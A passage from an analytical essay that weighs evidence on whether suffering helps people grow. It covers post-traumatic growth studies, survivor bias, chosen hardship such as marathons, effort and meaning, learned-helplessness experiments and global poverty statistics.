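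Mangelsdorf and colleagues collected studies of major life events that measured people repeatedly over time instead of asking them to estimate how much they had changed. From more than 200,000 records, they kept 122 studies with 98,436 participants. The studies covered bad events such as cancer, bereavement, floods and unemployment, and good ones such as marriage, childbirth and new jobs. In 60 studies, researchers had measured people before the event. The other 62 began afterwards, so they could show whether people were improving but not whether they ended up better than before the event.

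To compare so many questionnaires, the researchers put every change on one scale:

change = (later average − starting average) ÷ standard deviation at the start

The standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ from one another, so a change of 0.2 means that the average person moved by a fifth of that spread. The researchers then fitted a curve to the changes, using the natural logarithm of the months since the event, because people react most strongly at first and then level off:

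change = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × ln(months + 1)

For close relationships after illnesses, accidents and other bad physical events, *b*₀ was −0.48 and *b*₁ was 0.21. These rough estimates suggest that relationships got distinctly worse at first, returned to their old level after about nine months, and were about 0.2 better than before the event after two years.

The results differed from one kind of growth to another:

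| What the researchers measured | After bad events | Compared with good events |
|---|---|---|
| Close relationships | Worse at first, then better than before | Similar pattern, with some signs of a larger gain after bad events |
| Mastery (a sense of managing one's surroundings) | Worse at first, then better than before | Larger gains after good events |
| Self-esteem | No clear change at first, then a small rise | No significant difference in the studies that began before the event |
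| Meaning in life | No significant change | Only one study of a good event |
| Spirituality | No significant change | No studies of good events |

The result for meaning is surprising, since meaning is one of the benefits people most often attribute to suffering. It comes from only a few studies that began before the event, so later studies may not confirm it. It also doesn't contradict Frankl, who thought people could find meaning in unavoidable suffering, not that suffering would leave them with more meaning than before.

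If growth required suffering, bad events should produce more growth than good ones. Relationships were the only area where they may have done so, and that finding rests on a small number of good events. Several of those were births, and a new baby is hard on a marriage for reasons other than a lack of suffering.

None of this yet shows that the events caused the gains, because people change anyway. To find out, researchers have to compare the change in people who went through an event with the change in people who did not:

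effect of the event = change in the event group − change in the comparison group

Only 25 of the 122 studies had usable comparison groups of this kind. In those studies, people who had been through something terrible changed, on average, about as much as people who had not. The average difference between the groups was −0.03 for bad events and −0.08 for good events, both close to zero. Of the 30 comparisons with an available statistical test, 23 showed no significant difference.

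These results don't prove that bad events have no good effects. Individual results ranged from −0.48 to 0.52, so an average near zero could reflect gains for some people and losses for others. People in the comparison groups might also have had major events, such as a divorce in a group chosen for not having cancer, which would make the groups look more alike than they should. Only seven studies had carefully matched the two groups. But someone who claims that suffering makes people grow needs evidence, and the best comparisons available to Mangelsdorf and colleagues did not provide it.

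Two of the studies found that maltreated children later improved more in their social behaviour than other children, and Mangelsdorf and colleagues took this as support for growth. But the researchers first measured these children after the maltreatment, which could already have set them back, so the children may have improved faster because they were catching up. In one study, the maltreated children were still doing worse than the others four years later, and began to improve faster only after that.

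The search for studies ended in December 2014, but later writers describe similar evidence. Wright and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea that suffering can build virtue, mention a few studies that looked for a link between post-traumatic growth and a standard list of character strengths. None found a measurable link, though Wright and colleagues think the list has serious faults. *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, a study of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, cites a review that found little evidence of positive personality change after adversity, partly because few researchers had measured people's personalities beforehand.

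According to Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth*, some researchers at a conference in Chicago in May 2022 called findings of growth "largely illusory". That seems fair as a description of people's reports about themselves. It is too strong if it means that nobody changes for the better, since average relationships and self-esteem rose in the studies that began before the event. Researchers have not shown that the event caused these improvements, or that the suffering did.

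Most of these people also lived in rich countries. More than half of the 122 studies came from the United States, and Frazier's students were American undergraduates. Even firm evidence of growth in these groups would not show that an average person, with less money and medical care, would grow from the same illness.

### People who cannot answer

Every study of growth leaves out the people the event killed. Studies usually also leave out many of the people it harmed most, because they are too ill, too depressed or too busy surviving to fill in a questionnaire. Drawing conclusions about everyone from the people who remain is an error called survivor bias.

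Mangelsdorf and colleagues found that studies lost about 12 per cent of their participants on average, and that many reported results only for people who had stayed to the end. In studies of cancer and other life-threatening illnesses, people mostly dropped out because they had become much worse or had died. *Changing for Better or Worse?*, a study of soldiers sent to Iraq, had larger losses. It began with 479 soldiers, but researchers tested only 382 of them five months after deployment and 331 after fifteen months, so nearly a third were missing by the end. Soldiers might miss a test for many reasons, but if the worst affected were more likely to miss one, the rest would look healthier than the whole group.

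In an invented example, an illness strikes 100 people. It kills 20 of them and leaves 30 too ill to answer a questionnaire. The other 50 reply, and 30 of them say they have grown. Researchers had also tested everyone before the illness, and only 10 people show a measured improvement.

| Share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported growth among people who replied | 30 ÷ 50 | 60% |
| Reported growth among everyone the illness struck | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
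| Measured improvement among everyone the illness struck | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that 60 per cent of patients who answered had grown through their illness, but this would mislead most readers. The 30 per cent of all patients who reported growth is a minimum, since some of those too ill to answer might have reported it as well. But we can't assume that they resemble the patients who felt well enough to reply.

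Even the 10 per cent may be too high. If 8 out of 100 similar people who stayed healthy improved by the same amount over the same period, then the illness, which killed 20 people, accounts for a difference of about 2 people in 100.

Anyone reading a claim about growth can check for these errors:

- Missing non-survivors. The reader needs to know how many people the event struck, as well as how many replied.
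- No comparison group. Without one, ordinary ageing or good luck can look like a benefit of the event.
- Coping mistaken for change. If researchers only asked people how much they had grown, the answers may show how people are dealing with the event.
- Recovery mistaken for growth. People who are climbing back to their old level have not yet gained anything.

### Some adversity compared with none

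Even if severe trauma breaks people, moderate trouble may toughen them, as exercise strengthens muscles. The psychologist Richard Dienstbier argued that people who face limited stress, with time to recover, come to see later problems as manageable, while people sheltered from all stress never learn to cope with it. In his theory, people under constant stress don't become tough either, because they have no chance to recover.

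*Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (Seery, Holman and Silver, 2010) tested this idea on 2,398 American adults. A research company had recruited them to a survey panel by dialling random telephone numbers, and it gave internet access to households without it. Participants reported which of 37 bad events they had ever experienced, such as assault, bereavement, serious money troubles, their parents' divorce and natural disasters, and the researchers counted up to four instances of each. Between 2002 and 2004, the researchers measured distress, life satisfaction, difficulty with work and social life, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress related to the 11 September 2001 attacks.

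People who had been through some adversity did better on all four measures than either people who had been through a great deal or people who reported none. They were also the least affected by new misfortunes.

The researchers describe the relationship as a U-shaped curve. An invented formula shows how one works. If *A* is the number of bad events in someone's life, let

distress = 10 − 2*A* + 0.25*A*²

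In this example, someone with no bad events has a distress score of 10. The score is 6 with four events, 10 with eight, and 22 with twelve, so a little adversity lowers distress but a lot raises it.

This is better evidence for the usefulness of hardship than most reports of growth, because nobody had to estimate how much they had changed or why. Seery and colleagues can also point to experiments in which researchers exposed young monkeys to occasional stress. These monkeys later coped better with new stresses than monkeys that had not been exposed. The experimenters decided which monkeys to stress, so the difference is much easier to attribute to the stress itself.

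In the human study, nobody assigned people to different amounts of adversity, and the people who reported none may have been unusual in other ways. The list of events includes the illness and death of loved ones, and someone with few loved ones has fewer to lose. Loneliness could then explain both why such a person reports no adversity and why she is distressed. Seery and colleagues collected information on age, income, marital status and personality, which helps with some of these differences but cannot rule out all of them. The curve may also be misleading, because a U-shaped formula can turn upwards at the left-hand end even if people with no adversity are only about as well off as people with a little.

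A list of events also records hardship rather than suffering. Two people can lose their jobs, and one may be miserable for a year while the other is relieved. If the second person coped calmly and learned just as much, the useful part was having a problem to solve. This fits well with Dienstbier's theory that people become tougher by dealing successfully with manageable stress. How much control they need over that stress is a separate question, which matters mainly for hardship that people choose.

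Even if Seery and colleagues are right about the cause, a U-shaped curve means that only people who have had little adversity gain from more. A very sheltered person might be better off for some difficulty, but someone who has already lived through several bereavements and a spell of poverty would probably be worse off for another misfortune. Seery and colleagues don't give an ideal number of bad events, and they say the exact number matters little for their argument. Their results therefore don't support a policy of leaving people's troubles in place for their own good.

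### Does suffering teach compassion?

Brady thinks that people need to suffer to become compassionate, and some evidence supports him. Daniel Lim and David DeSteno (2015) found that people who had been through more severe adversity had more empathy, and that people with more empathy were more inclined to feel compassion for others in need. Greenberg and colleagues (2018) found that adults who reported a traumatic event in childhood had more empathy on average than adults who did not, and that some kinds of empathy were higher in those with more severe trauma. Brian Tomasik quotes both studies on his website, Reducing Suffering.

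These findings show that adversity and empathy go together, but not that one causes the other. A sensitive person may remember more of her childhood as traumatic, or admit to it more readily. Tomasik mentions one study in which researchers used ice to cause pain, which led participants to rate their own empathy higher. Self-ratings have the same weakness here as in the growth inventory, because someone who has just been in pain may feel more empathetic without treating anyone better.

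Other research suggests that people who have overcome a problem can be the hardest on those who still have it. In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (2015), Rachel Ruttan and colleagues asked people to judge a man who could not find work and ended up selling drugs. People who had overcome unemployment felt less compassion for him than people who were currently unemployed or never had been. In another experiment, people who had been bullied felt more compassion than others for a bullied teenager who was coping well, but less for one who lashed out. Ruttan and colleagues think people forget how hard an ordeal felt but remember that they overcame it.

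The two sets of findings are compatible. Someone who has been through a bad time may care more about suffering in general and still despise a person who fails to cope with what she got through. But the people who fail to cope are often the ones who most need compassion, so suffering is a poor way to learn compassion if that compassion doesn't extend to them.

Tomasik gives a different argument, from his own life. At 15 he developed an inflammation of the oesophagus that made eating so painful that for two or three months he lived on an occasional cracker or spoonful of cereal. He lost at least 30 pounds and had pain after meals for years. He thinks the illness is probably one reason he now regards preventing suffering as so urgent, and he suspects he would care less without it. He argues that his small amount of suffering may have prevented an enormous amount among animals and people not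 yet born, who vastly outnumber him.

Both steps of the argument are uncertain. Tomasik admits that he cannot compare himself with a version of himself who stayed healthy. He supports the first step by observing that many of the people he knows who work to reduce suffering have suffered severely themselves, but he has no exact figures. Survivor bias is also a problem here, because people whom suffering has made bitter or unable to work are unlikely to be among his colleagues. The second step is uncertain because it is hard to know how much suffering his work has prevented.

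He acknowledges evidence against his view. Many of the people he knows in Switzerland and Berlin who prioritize reducing suffering came to that priority through theory rather than hardship. He also says that too much suffering leads to desperation or depression, and that he has no energy to help others when he feels unwell.

People who learn compassion from their own suffering also tend to direct it at the same kind of suffering. A mother whose child has died of cancer may work for a cancer charity. Tomasik points out that rich and poor countries have different problems, so rich people who campaign against whatever has hurt them will neglect much of what hurts the poor. Animals cannot campaign at all. If a comfortable person wants to help people with illnesses she will never have, she needs some other way of learning to care about them.

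Tomasik suggests that novels, documentaries and honest pictures of violence might provide one, though he calls this mostly speculation. He still worries that if technology made severe pain optional for the rich and powerful, they might gradually stop caring about other people's pain because they would have little idea how bad it felt. His own experience gives him some hope, since he finds that his empathy has hardly faded in the years of comfort since his pain went away completely in about 2008.

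## Chosen hardship in comfortable lives

Hardly anyone in the studies of growth had chosen what happened to them. Marathon runners, mountaineers and parents, by contrast, take on something they know will be hard, and many of them count it among the best things they have ever done. If suffering is worth keeping anywhere, it is probably in chosen hardships like these. But a marathon involves effort and difficulty as well as suffering, and the effort may produce all of the benefit. If so, people could get the same benefit with less suffering.

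### Bloom's argument

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *The Sweet Spot* (2021) that people want many things besides pleasure, and that meaning matters to them just as much. A hedonist, who thinks people ultimately want only pleasure, can explain a lot of voluntary suffering as a way to get pleasure later, but mountaineering is harder to explain. In The Guardian's *Hedonism is overrated*, Bloom discusses the economist George Loewenstein's account of climbers' diaries, which describe frostbite, snow-blindness, hunger, fear and long hours of boredom in a small, smelly tent.

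Bloom also uses raising children as an example. He told Sean Illing, in *Can we live a good life without suffering?*, that nobody would choose to spend years with young children for the pleasure of it, yet most parents don't regret their choice. In some studies, parents score lower than other people on happiness but higher on meaning.

Bloom also points out that people who call their lives meaningful report more anxiety and struggle than those who call them happy, and that the jobs people find most meaningful, such as medicine, often involve other people's pain. Neither observation shows that suffering produces the meaning. A nurse presumably finds her work meaningful because she relieves pain, and she has no reason to want her patients to suffer more.

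Bloom's other argument uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person the experience of the best life imaginable while she lay wired up on a table, convinced that it was all real. Bloom would refuse because he wants to look after the people he loves, not just feel as if he did. This is a good argument against hedonism, but it does little to show that suffering is useful, because someone can refuse the machine and still want a real life with much less pain.

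Bloom limits his case to suffering that people choose. He thinks unchosen suffering is awful and best avoided, and Illing stresses that Bloom's book isn't pro-suffering. Leigh Bureau's *The Sweet Spot*, a speakers' agency's page about the book, goes further and claims that a life without chosen suffering would be empty. Bloom's examples establish only the much weaker claim that many people choose to suffer for good reasons.

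Parenthood only partly fits the definition of chosen hardship, which a person takes on freely, understands and can stop. Most parents choose to have children, but they can't know beforehand what it will be like, and they can't stop being parents. Much of the suffering also seems to have little to do with the child. Bloom mentions a study of 42 countries in which parenthood reduced happiness most in the United States, probably because of problems with child care. If he is right about the cause, a nursery place would relieve some of the misery without taking away anything that makes the child worth having.

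### Effort and meaning

People value things more when they have worked for them. Michael Norton and his colleagues found that people put a higher price on a plain IKEA box they had assembled than on one an expert had built. They also found that this "IKEA effect" disappeared when people failed to finish or took apart what they had built, so effort alone was evidently not enough.

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht and his colleagues at the University of Toronto have tested whether effort also makes an activity feel more meaningful. He describes several of their experiments in *Doing it the Hard Way*, an episode of the podcast Hidden Brain. In one, people saw a four-digit number and added 3 to each digit, so 4162 became 7495. Another group added 0, so they only had to remember the number and repeat it. Both tasks are pointless, but the people who added 3 found theirs more important and more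 meaningful. Some also felt that they were mastering something.

This is good evidence that effort raises the meaning people report, because the researchers decided who did the harder task. It is much weaker evidence about suffering, because adding 3 takes more effort and may also feel worse, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Researchers could separate them by having both groups add 3 while one group sat on painful chairs. If that group found the sums more meaningful, the suffering would be adding to the meaning they reported.

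Inzlicht's group also asked people to rate 40 to 50 everyday activities, such as parties, homework, exercise and doing their taxes. The more effort an activity took, the less pleasure people got from it and the more meaning they found in it. This seems to support Bloom, but *A comparison of transient experiential wellbeing across health enhancing behaviours* (2026) complicates that interpretation. It used the American Time Use Survey to study how people felt during exercise, volunteering, reading, religious activity and socialising. For each activity, people were happier and had less stress, tiredness, sadness and pain when they found it very meaningful.

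The two results are compatible. Doing one's taxes may be more meaningful than having a bath, and also less fun. But among people who are exercising, those who find it very meaningful tend to hurt less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pain creates the meaning.

In a third study, people either wrote a short essay themselves or had ChatGPT write one. People's own essays got marks in the high 60s and ChatGPT's in the 80s, yet people found writing their own more meaningful. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) add in *Against frictionless AI* that people wanted as much money for their own mediocre prose as for ChatGPT's polished version. Effort may explain this, but someone who writes her own essay also says what she thinks, and she might care about that even if the words came easily.

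People may also exaggerate the meaning of hard work to justify having done it. It is unpleasant to believe that one has suffered for nothing, a discomfort psychologists call cognitive dissonance, so people decide that the suffering was worth it. Inzlicht admits that this may have happened to him. In his twenties he went on a hike in Turkey that he expected to last two to four hours. It took more than six in burning heat, with a guide who didn't know the route well. He says it felt like torture, and afterwards he decided that it had shown him he was tougher than he thought.

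In a review of the research, Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025), in *Effort paradox redux*, consider three ways to explain why people both avoid effort and value it:

- People enjoy the results of effort and mistakenly credit the effort itself.
- People seek effort only when it brings them the largest reward, so there is no paradox.
- Disliking effort keeps people from doing too much, and valuing it keeps them from doing too little.

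On the first two explanations, effort is valuable only for its results, so a person who could get the same results without it would lose nothing. On the third, effort has a lasting role, but its unpleasantness limits how much effort people make. The value doesn't come from the unpleasantness in any of the three.

Some related findings are also shaky. Bogdanov (2026) notes that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an apparent effect of past mental effort on people's choices.

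### How much effort, and does it have to feel bad?

Campbell, Chung and Inzlicht report in *Why a work challenge is a good thing* that people find harder tasks more meaningful, but only up to a point, and that they seem to dislike tasks they are bound to fail. In *Deriving Mental Energy From Task Completion*, people's average score for good mood was 4.99 after a low-effort task, 4.96 after a moderate one and 4.45 after a very demanding one. They also felt somewhat less competent after the most demanding task, perhaps because it was much harder than they had expected.

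Zohar and colleagues describe the relationship between effort and meaning as an inverted U. They defend difficulty but welcome the removal of what they call excess friction, by which they mean obstacles that are tedious or insurmountable and teach people very little. They cite washing machines as one technology that removes it.

Effort usually feels bad. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, combined 170 studies and found a strong association between mental effort and unpleasant feelings. For people as they are now, a life full of effort will contain some unpleasantness, but the amount varies. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* found that people who were interested in a task were willing to work harder at it and felt less tired. The effect was small but appeared in several studies. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's research on "flow" describes people so absorbed in a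 demanding activity that they forget to eat and don't want to stop.

People can also learn to like effort. In *The pleasure of effort* (2025), Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues rewarded some of their 194 participants for working hard on a mental task, then gave everyone a new task with no reward. The people whose effort had earned rewards showed more activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling after the hard work, rather than during it. This suggests that they enjoyed having made the effort, not the strain itself.

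Sometimes people choose effort because doing nothing feels worse. In another of Inzlicht's experiments, people repeatedly chose between a small mental task and ten seconds of rest, and tended to choose the task. Hedonism can explain this, because boredom is unpleasant too.

### Difficulties that help people learn

Students learn better when they have to struggle a little. Instead of rereading a chapter, for example, they can close the book and try to recall it, which is slower and produces more mistakes. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call such obstacles desirable difficulties. They help because recalling and reorganising information makes people remember it longer.

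PsyPost's *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* describes a study in which students worked on an assignment with or without a chatbot. Students with the chatbot spent 3.2 hours on average, and the others spent 5.8. The students without it scored higher on a later test, even after the researchers adjusted for the difference in time.

Here the difficulty is useful, and an easier method that skipped the recalling would not replace it. But the recalling doesn't have to be unpleasant. A child who plays a quiz game with her brother recalls as much as a child who does the same questions in tears, and she is probably more willing to play again tomorrow. Frustration might still help a student notice that her method isn't working, much as pain warns of injury, but a teacher could often help her notice by pointing out the mistake.

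### Pain that people enjoy

People eat chillies that burn their mouths, sit in saunas and watch films that make them cry. The psychologist Paul Rozin calls this benign masochism. He argues that the body reacts as if it were in danger while the mind knows it is safe, and that people enjoy the mismatch.

In these cases the unpleasant sensation is part of the appeal, since few people would order a bland vindaloo. But it is often not suffering in Brady's sense, because someone who reaches for more chilli sauce doesn't want the burn to stop. If it gets so bad that she wants it to stop, she is usually no longer enjoying it.

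Bloom prefers a simpler explanation, based on contrast. A hot bath stings at first, which makes the comfort afterwards feel better. The person may suffer briefly, and that suffering helps cause the pleasure, but very little is needed, and sometimes none. Bloom describes gamblers who feel quite pleased to lose $10 because they thought they would lose $50. The contrast is with a loss they only expected, so even this mechanism gives no reason to want an experience worse than a sting or a scare.

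### Achievements and games

The arguments so far value hardship for its effects, but the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that difficulty is part of what makes an achievement valuable. She defines an achievement as a difficult process by which someone competently brings about a result, where "difficult" means that it takes intense effort. The result needn't matter much in itself. She thinks achievements are valuable partly because it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities, including the will, which intense effort exercises fully.

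Trying harder barely helps with some difficult tasks. Otto, a psychologist who studies mental effort, gives the example of making out a blurred image. Bradford's account does not cover these tasks, because she values the effort.

An achievement on this account can be hard without being unpleasant, like solving a crossword. Probably the best argument for counting suffering as part of an achievement is that a cellist who hates practising uses her will more than one who loves it, because she also has to overcome her wish to stop. But this makes suffering one obstacle among many, and a harder piece of music would serve as well. The argument also implies that marathon runners could achieve more by wearing shoes that hurt, yet runners who care very much about achievement buy the most comfortable shoes they can find.

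Bernard Suits, another philosopher, explains why people would want obstacles at all. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His definition has four parts, which golf illustrates:

1. There is a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
2. The rules allow only certain means, such as hitting the ball with a club.
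3. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole.
4. The players accept the rules just so that they can play.

Mountaineering is a good example. Some climbers refuse bottled oxygen because it would remove part of the obstacle they came for, but they still wear gloves, since frostbite is a risk of the game and not part of its point. Suits thought that people who no longer had to work for anything would spend their lives playing games. If he is right, a future could keep all the difficulty that people enjoy and very little of the suffering that now comes with it.

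His fourth condition also excludes a great deal of hardship. Someone who walks ten kilometres for water because there is no tap has overcome an obstacle, but she isn't playing a game, because she can't give up and go home as a golfer can.

### Being able to make it stop

Experiments on animals show that the same bad experience can have different effects depending on whether the animal can control it. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes this research, which Seligman and Maier began in the 1960s. They compared three groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group received electric shocks and could end each one by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with a dog in the first and received shocks that started and stopped at the same moments, but nothing it did affected them. The third group received no shocks.

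The researchers then put every dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned this easily, and so did dogs that had received no earlier shocks. Dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks mostly failed to learn. The shocks alone could not explain the difference between the dogs that had been able to stop them and those that had not, because both groups had received identical shocks.

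Later experiments used rats, which could stop a shock to the tail by turning a wheel. Baratta and colleagues define control by comparing two probabilities:

control = P(shock stops, if the rat turns the wheel) − P(shock stops, if it does not)

For a rat with a working wheel, the first probability is close to 1 and the second is close to 0. For its partner, the difference between them is zero, because a shock that ends just as the partner turns its wheel would have ended anyway.

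Seligman and Maier first thought that the animals without control had learned to be helpless. Later research on rats' brains suggests instead that prolonged shock causes the passivity by itself, through brainstem cells that release serotonin. When an animal has control, the front part of its brain detects this and quietens those cells. If so, long suffering does damage unless something, such as control, prevents it.

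Early experience of control also protected animals later. Dogs that had first learned to stop shocks did not become passive after shocks they couldn't stop, an effect the researchers called immunization. This agrees with Dienstbier's theory of toughness, but the protection came from control. The dogs needed something to control, though it didn't necessarily have to hurt as much as the shocks did.

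Control didn't make the shocks harmless either. Both groups of shocked rats had the same rise in stress hormones, ran less on their wheels and lost some of their taste for sugar water. In the early experiments, the failure to escape lasted only two or three days. Most of the later research used male rats. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype* mentions evidence that the harm may come from being unable to predict the shocks rather than being unable to stop them.

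Some evidence comes from people. *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* reports the effect in its title, and *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) links repeated experience of having no control to depression. The experiments closest to a marathon are much older. Around 1970, David Glass and Jerome Singer had people work through bursts of loud noise. Some had a button that would stop the noise, but the experimenters asked them not to press it unless they had to, and hardly anyone did. Afterwards, the people with a button kept trying for longer at insoluble puzzles than people who had heard the same noise without one.

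A runner who never drops out may still benefit from knowing that she could, like someone who never presses the button. Choosing to begin a hardship is not enough for this benefit. A man who volunteers for the army and then can't leave has chosen his hardship but given up the power to end it.

### What the snowy half-marathon had going for it

Hidden Brain tells the story of Mary Pan, a doctor in Seattle who ran a half-marathon on a forest trail in several inches of snow. Her fingers and feet went numb and she slipped several times. After five kilometres she was soaked, freezing and exhausted. She finished, took a cup of hot chocolate and caught the shuttle bus back to her car. She says she learned from the race that she can do difficult things.

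Five conditions helped to make this hardship useful to her:

- Choice. Pan signed up because she wanted a challenge. Iso-Ahola and Baumeister (2023), in *Leisure and meaning in life*, argue that what makes something leisure is mainly a person's sense of freedom, more than the activity itself.
- A limit. The race had a finishing line, and a colleague who lived near the course had offered to collect her if she got stuck.
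- Recovery. She could go home, get warm and rest for as long as she needed.
- Purpose. She was going through a difficult period in her life and wanted to try something new.
- Recognition. Other people understand what it means to finish a race. Pan still remembers the coach who praised her, when she was 11 or 12, for finishing a hurdles race while bleeding.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Experiments support the importance of being able to stop, and recovery is central to Dienstbier's theory, but the case for recognition rests mostly on stories like Pan's. Her numb feet seem to have contributed nothing. She says the pain kept her from fully enjoying a beautiful morning, and she could have broken an ankle.

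Someone like Pan who reports that hardship was good for her may well be right, but that doesn't mean the same amount of cold and exhaustion would be good for a person who can't go home. She has little reason to mention the five conditions because they are ordinary to her, so a listener hears about the snow and overlooks them.

People who choose hardship are also unusual. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, a set of five studies with 3,323 participants, found that the tendency to get meaning from effort is a stable trait, stronger in some people than in others. Suppose that 20 people in a town of 100 would each gain 5 units of well-being from training for a marathon, and the other 80 would each lose 2. If only the 20 sign up, the average runner gains 5, and she can honestly recommend it to everyone. If the whole town had to run, the average result would be

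(20 × 5 − 80 × 2) ÷ 100 = −0.6

so the town would be worse off, even though every volunteer had told the truth.

Even the trait may partly reflect people's circumstances. Campbell and colleagues report that people who score highly on their ten-item scale tend to be more satisfied at work and earn more, and they suspect that the trait helps cause this. But one of the items is "When I work hard, it rarely makes a difference". A lawyer whose long hours have led to promotion will disagree, while a farmer who has lost three harvests to drought may agree because the statement is true of his farm.

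Bloom thinks his preferences would be different in some circumstances. He told Illing that if he were in prison, or in some other desperate situation, he would much rather have the experience machine.

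## Hunger, illness and untreated pain in average lives

Most people are less desperate than a prisoner and less comfortable than Mary Pan. To judge whether suffering is useful to them, we have to know what they go through and how much choice they have about it.

### Who the average person is

The median income, which half the world's people live below, is a better guide to ordinary lives than the mean, because a few very rich people pull the mean up. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 3.7 billion people, nearly half of humanity, live on less than $8.30 a day, so the median person probably lives on a little more than that.

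These are international dollars, each of which buys what one dollar bought in the United States in 2021. The figure therefore allows for lower prices in poor countries. Our World in Data's *Incomes across the distribution* (2026) explains that surveys in most poorer countries measure what people consume, including the value of food they grow themselves. An Our World in Data article (2021) put the median at $6.70, but it used older prices and the World Bank has since revised its data.

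The table combines the World Bank's figures for 2026 with 2025 estimates from the WHO's *UN report* (2026), which summarises a study of food and nutrition by five UN agencies. The last row comes from Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025).

| Condition | People | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Undernourished | 645 million | 7.8% |
| Living on less than $3 a day (extreme poverty) | 811 million | about 10% |
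| Sometimes having to eat less, or worse, than they need (moderate or severe food insecurity) | 2.1 billion | 25.8% |
| Unable to afford a healthy diet | 2.69 billion | 32.7% |
| Living on less than $8.30 a day | 3.7 billion | nearly half |
| Living on less than about $30 a day, roughly the British poverty line | most people | 80% |

So the average person is not starving. Estimates of hunger are uncertain, but even the top of the range in the European Commission's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) is 696 million people, far below half of humanity. Hunger is falling again, though it still affects 61 million more people than in 2019, according to Down To Earth's *Global hunger falls in 2025 but world remains off track* (2026). Extreme poverty has also become much rarer since 1990, when it affected around 2.3 billion people according to the World Bank's *Poverty*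 page, but progress has slowed in the past decade.

People who argue about suffering often contrast a rich person who runs marathons with a malnourished person, and treat the malnourished person as typical. Starvation is a good objection to the claim that all suffering is useful, but it has little bearing on the average person, whose troubles are more likely to be a bad back, a debt or a sick parent. A defender of suffering could fairly reply that some of those troubles might teach people something.

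Hunger varies greatly by region. A fifth of Africans are undernourished, compared with 6 per cent of people in Asia, and two-thirds of Africans cannot afford a healthy diet. Small children are also worse off than the figures for the whole population suggest. Only 30.8 per cent of children aged 6 to 23 months eat a minimally diverse diet, and 150 million children under five are stunted, meaning they are much too short for their age, usually because of poor nutrition and repeated illness.

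Even with enough to eat, the average person doesn't live comfortably. A healthy diet cost an average of $4.28 a day in 2025, about half of $8.30, although the two figures may use slightly different dollars. GlobalDev, a blog about development research, proposes $21.50 a day in 2017 prices as the point where more consumption starts to matter much less to well-being. The average person lives on far less than that. Many people above the extreme poverty line have no clean water near their homes and cook over fires that fill the house with smoke.

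The World Bank adds that most people living on less than $8.30 are one shock away from falling back into poverty. An invented example shows how such a risk builds up. Suppose that a family has a 10 per cent chance each year of an illness or crop failure that it cannot pay for, and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one such year in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so about two families in three would go through it, although in any single year nine in ten would be fine. A survey taken on one day makes deprivation look like the problem of a fixed minority, when many other people pass in and out of it.

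The average person's health has improved in a similar way. The Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle coordinates, put life expectancy in 2023 at about 74 years for the world, 83 in high-income regions and 62 in sub-Saharan Africa. It measures ill health in disability-adjusted life years:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

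Long-lasting conditions such as heart disease, diabetes, depression and back pain now account for nearly two-thirds of all disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). But DALYs measure lost health rather than suffering. Researchers weight each condition by asking people which of two patients is healthier, and a painless early death adds many DALYs. The study is therefore better evidence of which illnesses the average person is likely to get than of how much those illnesses hurt.

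### Fasting and starving

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes chosen hardship from deprivation by comparing fasting with starving. A rich man who fasts may eat as little as a poor man who starves, but the rich man could choose to eat. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen uses "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and "capability" for the range of functionings she could achieve. The two men have the same functioning with respect to food but very different capabilities.

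Suppose that two women each live on 900 calories a day for a week. One has a full kitchen and is fasting for religious reasons. The other is a labourer whose employer hasn't paid her. Four of the conditions that made Pan's race useful to her come out like this:

| Condition | The woman who fasts | The woman who starves |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | She decided to start and can eat whenever she wants | She has no food to refuse |
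| Limit | She knows which day the fast ends | She doesn't know when her employer will pay her |
| Recovery | She eats well afterwards and can rest | She goes on doing heavy work and may have to borrow for food |
| Purpose | Going hungry is part of a practice she values | Her hunger does nothing for her |

People are also likely to respect the first woman for fasting, while the second may be ashamed and hide her hunger from her neighbours.

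As with Seligman and Maier's paired dogs, only one of the two women can end her hunger. Being able to end it does not protect her body, and both women would waste away if they went hungry for two months. The woman who fasts is safer mainly because she would start eating again long before then.

Some hardship falls between chosen and imposed. A mother who skips meals so that her children can eat chooses to go hungry for an excellent reason, but her only alternative is to let them go hungry instead. People can admire what she does without wanting food to stay scarce. For hardship to count as fully chosen, a person needs an acceptable alternative as well as a purpose.

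Many poor people may mind their circumstances less than outsiders imagine. Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often stop wanting what they can't have. A widow who has always eaten last may say she is content. If she is, she suffers less than an outsider would expect, but she is still deprived, and poor nutrition still makes her ill.

The average person probably has some hardships she values and others she would end if she could. A factory worker in Java may fast during Ramadan and value it highly. In the same month she may work with a toothache because she can't afford a dentist. The value of the fast to her is no reason to leave her tooth untreated.

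### What malnutrition does to children

To grow from a hard time, a person has to remember it, think about it, and plan to act differently. Some kinds of deprivation damage these abilities before the person is old enough to use them.

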